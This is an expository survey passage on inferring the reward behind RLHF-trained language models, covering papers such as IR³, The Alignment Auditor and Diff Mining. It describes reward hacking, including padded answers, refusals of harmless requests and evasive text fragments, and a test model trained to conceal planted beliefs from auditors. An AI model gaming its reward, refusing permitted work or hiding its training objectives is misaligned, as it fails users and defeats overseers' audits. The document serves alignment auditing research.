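Often nobody can collect more demonstrations. A designer can then accept that many rewards fit the existing demonstrations and choose a plan that does tolerably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the feasible reward set. They contrast this with the common practice of picking one reward from the set and acting as if it were true.

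After the open corridor, b could still be anywhere between −9 and 1. Suppose the learner's agent is in B when an eight-step detour becomes necessary. Taking the detour loses at most 5.22, if b is 1, while staying could lose 94.78, if b is −9. The cautious agent takes the detour, but it might still lose more than half of the 10 it could have earned. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task, and a designer can use it to decide whether more feedback is worth collecting. If the demonstrator had also taken a seven-step detour, b could be at most 0.53 and the eight-step detour would lose at most 0.53.

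The method needs no probabilities for the candidate rewards, but an extreme candidate can determine the decision even if it is implausible. A learner with reliable probabilities can instead maximise its expected return, which is often less cautious.

In a small simulation, Alice drives on a three-lane road and values three kinds of object at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much better a policy of always steering right is for her than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, were compatible with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have given an answer wrong by 1.64. The range also includes 0, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred, and the learner's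 best estimate alone would not have shown this.

The paper's algorithm handles only questions about the difference between two given policies. It can combine comparisons with demonstrations from several environments if someone specifies how far from optimal each demonstrator may be. Its guarantee depends on these specifications and every comparison being correct. One wrong answer from Alice could remove her true reward from the feasible set, and the error could then exceed 0.82 without any warning.

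## Can a known training goal be recovered from a language model's behaviour?

Researchers can also plant a reward in a language model, because one stage of a chat model's training often uses an explicit reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a network called a reward model to score responses, usually using people's comparisons of them. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The reward model is the planted reward, which the learner has to infer from the language model's text.

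### A language model as the demonstrator

The trained language model is the demonstrator. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or part of one. The dynamics are simple because each action adds its token to the text. Later studies simplify this by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Episodes then last one step, so the learner can't mistake the value of a later state for a reward. This setup suits answers to single questions, but not tasks that take many steps.

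Most patterns in a language model's text, such as its grammar and favourite phrases, come from earlier training on other people's writing. A learner that saw only the final model would have to explain all of them with the reward. Comparing the model before and after RLHF removes the patterns that were already there. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy for a prompt x then gives each response y a probability

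π_after(y|x) proportional to π_before(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/λ).

The reward is therefore λ log(π_after/π_before), plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose a model answers a complaint with an apology 20% of the time, an insult 20% of the time and a stock phrase 60% of the time. After training, it gives them 30%, 10% and 60% of the time. With λ = 1, the apology's reward is log(1.5) − log(0.5) = 1.10 higher than the insult's, and the stock phrase's reward is in between. The habit reward, log π_after, would wrongly rank the stock phrase highest.

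The unknown constant is the one free number per state that Cao and colleagues found. It doesn't affect which response to a prompt is best, but because of it, we can't tell from behaviour whether responses to one prompt earn more reward than responses to another. If λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too.

The formula also assumes perfect training. RLHF only approximates the best policy, and it can teach a model something other than the planted goal, as training did with the CoinRun agent. A mismatch between the inferred and planted rewards can therefore come from the language model's training, the reward learner, or both.

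### Picking out the trained model's response

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer the reward without calculating the probability of any text. Their method has three steps:

1. For each prompt, collect one response from the trained model and four from the starting model.
2. Give all five to a separate network of 98 million parameters, which assigns each a score. The exponential of a score, divided by the sum of all five exponentials, is the predicted probability that the response came from the trained model.
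3. Adjust the network to raise the predicted probability of the correct response.

The scores approach the reward because of Bayes' theorem. If a particular response came from the trained model, the probability of the whole set is the product of all five responses' probabilities under the starting model, times exp(R/λ) for that response, divided by a constant for the prompt. Only exp(R/λ) differs between the candidates, so the other factors cancel. In the example, a learner with the true reward would pick the apology out of a set with four insults with probability 3/(3 + 4), or 43%, compared with 20% by guessing.

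Beigi and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and used five public reward models as planted rewards. The table gives averages of three runs with 95% confidence intervals. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two rewards order the responses. The next two columns show how often the rewards agree on which of two responses is better and how much their top-scoring tenths of the responses overlap.

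| Planted reward model | Rank correlation | Agreement on pairs | Overlap in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 86.2 ± 0.6% | 91.4 ± 0.8% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 87.8 ± 0.5% | 93.2 ± 0.7% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 ± 0.01 | 85.5 ± 0.7% | 90.8 ± 0.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 87.1 ± 0.5% | 92.5 ± 0.7% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 83.8 ± 0.7% | 88.9 ± 0.9% |

Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction that the correlation is at least 0.89 in every case, but their results range from 0.81 to 0.89. More data would probably not have raised the correlations much. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, then stayed there with 100,000. A larger reward network didn't help either. They suggest that the remaining limit is how much information the contrast between the two models contains, but imperfect RLHF could also produce this plateau.

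High agreement on existing text doesn't guarantee that a reward is safe to optimise, as the spinning arm in Reacher showed. Beigi and colleagues therefore trained the starting model again on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with the original trained models and chose the new ones 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. For ArmoRM-8B, the whole confidence interval was below 50%.

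The starting model earned a true reward of 2.15, the original trained model 4.55 and the model retrained on the recovered reward 4.41, so retraining recovered 94% of the original gain. Copying the trained model's responses by supervised learning reached only 3.78, but direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model, reached 4.52. A model can therefore come close to the original's score without a separately recovered reward, so a close score is limited evidence that such a reward is right. The retraining also used the original settings, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weaker penalty would have been a harder test because it would have given the new model more room to exploit errors in the recovered reward.

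### What the recovered reward revealed about reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. For instance, if a reward model scores long answers too highly, a language model can learn to pad its answers.

Beigi and colleagues looked for such flaws by splitting the recovered reward into parts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each response by a few active features from a long list. Because the last layer of their reward network computes a weighted sum, they could write each score as a sum of contributions from these features. They then flagged the features that contributed at least two standard deviations more than usual in a small set of responses already known to be hacked.

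For a model that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o's descriptions of the text that activated each one fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, 19 features covered stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

Labels like these can sound more convincing than they should. Better evidence came from penalising the flagged features and retraining the model, which cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly raised correct refusals of harmful ones, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The features therefore affected behaviour as their labels suggested.

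The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking in advance. It can show which parts of a reward support a known problem, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it is less useful for a problem nobody has anticipated.

### Different rewards with similar accuracy

Joselowitz and colleagues trained much smaller models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then inferred the reward with a maximum-margin method, which searches for a reward that scores the trained model's non-toxic text well above the starting model's toxic text. On 500 test comments, half of them toxic, the reward inferred from the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and the reward inferred from the larger model classified 89% correctly.

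The learned reward was slightly more accurate on labelled text than the planted classifier. A learner can beat the planted reward only by disagreeing with it on some comments, so this accuracy does not measure how well the learner recovered the reward. The examples also gave the learner a strong hint by contrasting toxic with non-toxic text. Toxicity is an easy goal to find, much like forward speed in the running tasks, since almost any reward that penalises insults will pass the test.

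The learner produced a new version of the reward after each of 60 passes through training. Eight versions for the smaller model had similarly high accuracy but scored text differently. Some gave toxic text large negative scores, while others gave non-toxic text large positive scores. Part of this difference is harmless, because adding a constant to every score turns one pattern into the other. A difference in scale can matter, because larger scores move a retrained model further from its starting point if the penalty for moving away stays the same. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength because designers can choose the version that suits their purpose. But an auditor who wants to know which reward was used in training has no basis for choosing among them.

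They also retrained the models on the inferred rewards. The smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.4% before training, 6.7% after the original RLHF and 6.2% after retraining. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The original RLHF had hardly changed the larger model, so getting a similar result from retraining is only weak evidence that the inferred reward was right. In another run, RLHF had gone badly and the reward inferred from the smaller model was no better than chance. Retraining on that reward raised toxicity to 16.5%.

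Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs of responses that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method requires a wider margin between the scores in these pairs. They prove that this shrinks the set of acceptable rewards, but any extra requirement would do so. The wider margin can also exclude the true reward if that reward scores two responses almost equally.

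They also measured a STARC distance from the planted reward, here on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows the results for Pythia-410M. The F1 score combines two kinds of classification error, and higher is better.

| Method | F1 score | Distance from planted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on uncertain pairs | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on uncertain pairs and those that conflict with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

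The best classifier was further from the planted reward than the ordinary method was, although the paper's text claims the opposite. The version that came closest used toxicity labels during training, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have. When the researchers retrained a 360-million-parameter model, about 6% of its outputs were toxic with their method's reward, 9% with an ordinary inferred reward, and 4% with the planted one.

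### Reporting uncertainty about the reward

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards, because a single inferred reward doesn't show which of its scores are reliable. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. The learner updates the distribution in five rounds, using pairs of responses from before and after RLHF.

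Models from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B were trained for low toxicity, and two Llama models were trained for helpfulness. The reward inferred for toxicity ranked the trained model's response first in 75% of pairs with the one-billion-parameter Llama and 77% with the eight-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, the figure was about 73% with both models, so model size made little difference for either goal.

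Retraining on the average reward after the first round led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" instead of answering. Retraining on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the planted reward did.

The researchers treat a narrower distribution as evidence that the ambiguity has shrunk. Five rounds gave a much narrower distribution than one, although accuracy was almost the same (75% and 76%). But exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive together or in five parts, so the difference in width must come from the amount of data or from the researchers' approximation. A narrow distribution can also be concentrated on the wrong reward if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features.

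Uncertainty about the reward helped identify unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, a random affected response had higher uncertainty than a random normal one 86% to 88% of the time. Ranking the responses by a toxicity classifier's score instead gave 55% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty and distance from the training data. Much of this correlation probably follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as its features move away from their average.

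### Fitting a psychological model instead

A learner can also reduce the number of possible rewards by assuming in advance what the demonstrator might care about. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) borrow a psychological model of polite speech. For example, they ask a language model what someone who thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five would say about it. The eight possible answers are four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing".

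The psychological model assumes that speakers balance three aims: being informative, being kind, and showing the listener how they balance the first two. It treats speakers as Boltzmann-rational, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the three aims, so only a few weights are unknown. Eight possible answers at each of five star ratings give 35 independent frequencies, which can determine the weights far better than they could determine an unconstrained reward.

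The method doesn't need a copy of the model from before RLHF, so the researchers could apply it to closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering gave more weight to information than to kindness. The researchers had no planted reward to compare the inferred weights with, but they could partly check them by telling the models to be informative or kind. The weights moved in the expected direction, and by more than they do in people.

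The weights are meaningful only to the extent that the three aims explain the model's choices. If a model favours an answer for some other reason, such as how common the phrase is, the fit will still attribute the choice to information, kindness or self-presentation.

Murthy and colleagues also followed open models through training. The starting model and its earlier training data appeared to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the training method did. This is a reason to compare a model with its starting point before attributing its behaviour to the RLHF reward.

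### New prompts and newer models

The studies with planted rewards included some tests on new text. Joselowitz and colleagues tested their retrained models on a second set of prompts, and Patel and colleagues tested their reward on comments written by people. The goal in both tests was still to avoid toxicity, so a reward that merely responded to toxic words could pass these tests too.

A harder test would use prompts on which two plausible goals favour different responses. Suppose the planted reward favours detailed answers, and the training prompts all ask for explanations. Those answers will also be long, so a reward for length may fit almost as well. A question with a one-word answer would separate the two goals, just as the roadblock separated rewards 1 and 2. Retraining on prompts like this would show whether the learner had recovered the planted goal or only something correlated with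 it, such as length.

The demonstrators with planted rewards were also small or old by the standards of 2026. The largest had eight billion parameters, and the main model in *IR³* belongs to a family released in 2023. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, responses were only about 20 tokens long. Patel and colleagues describe testing models with more than 70 billion parameters as a necessary next step. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the methods can recover the goals of current models that carry out long tasks.

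Some newer methods try to make the inferred goal easier to read. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reduces expert demonstrations and a model's own responses to a small set of features that the designer chooses and names, then learns a reward that separates the two. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but the reward can't include anything the features leave out.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares models' scores for possible next tokens to find hidden training objectives, without fitting a reward. One test used a model that researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, then trained to hide what it had learned. The method picked out words such as "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which match planted claims about a programming language and recipes. A single word can show a topic but not whether the training favoured or penalised it. An auditor could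 use such words to choose prompts on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree.
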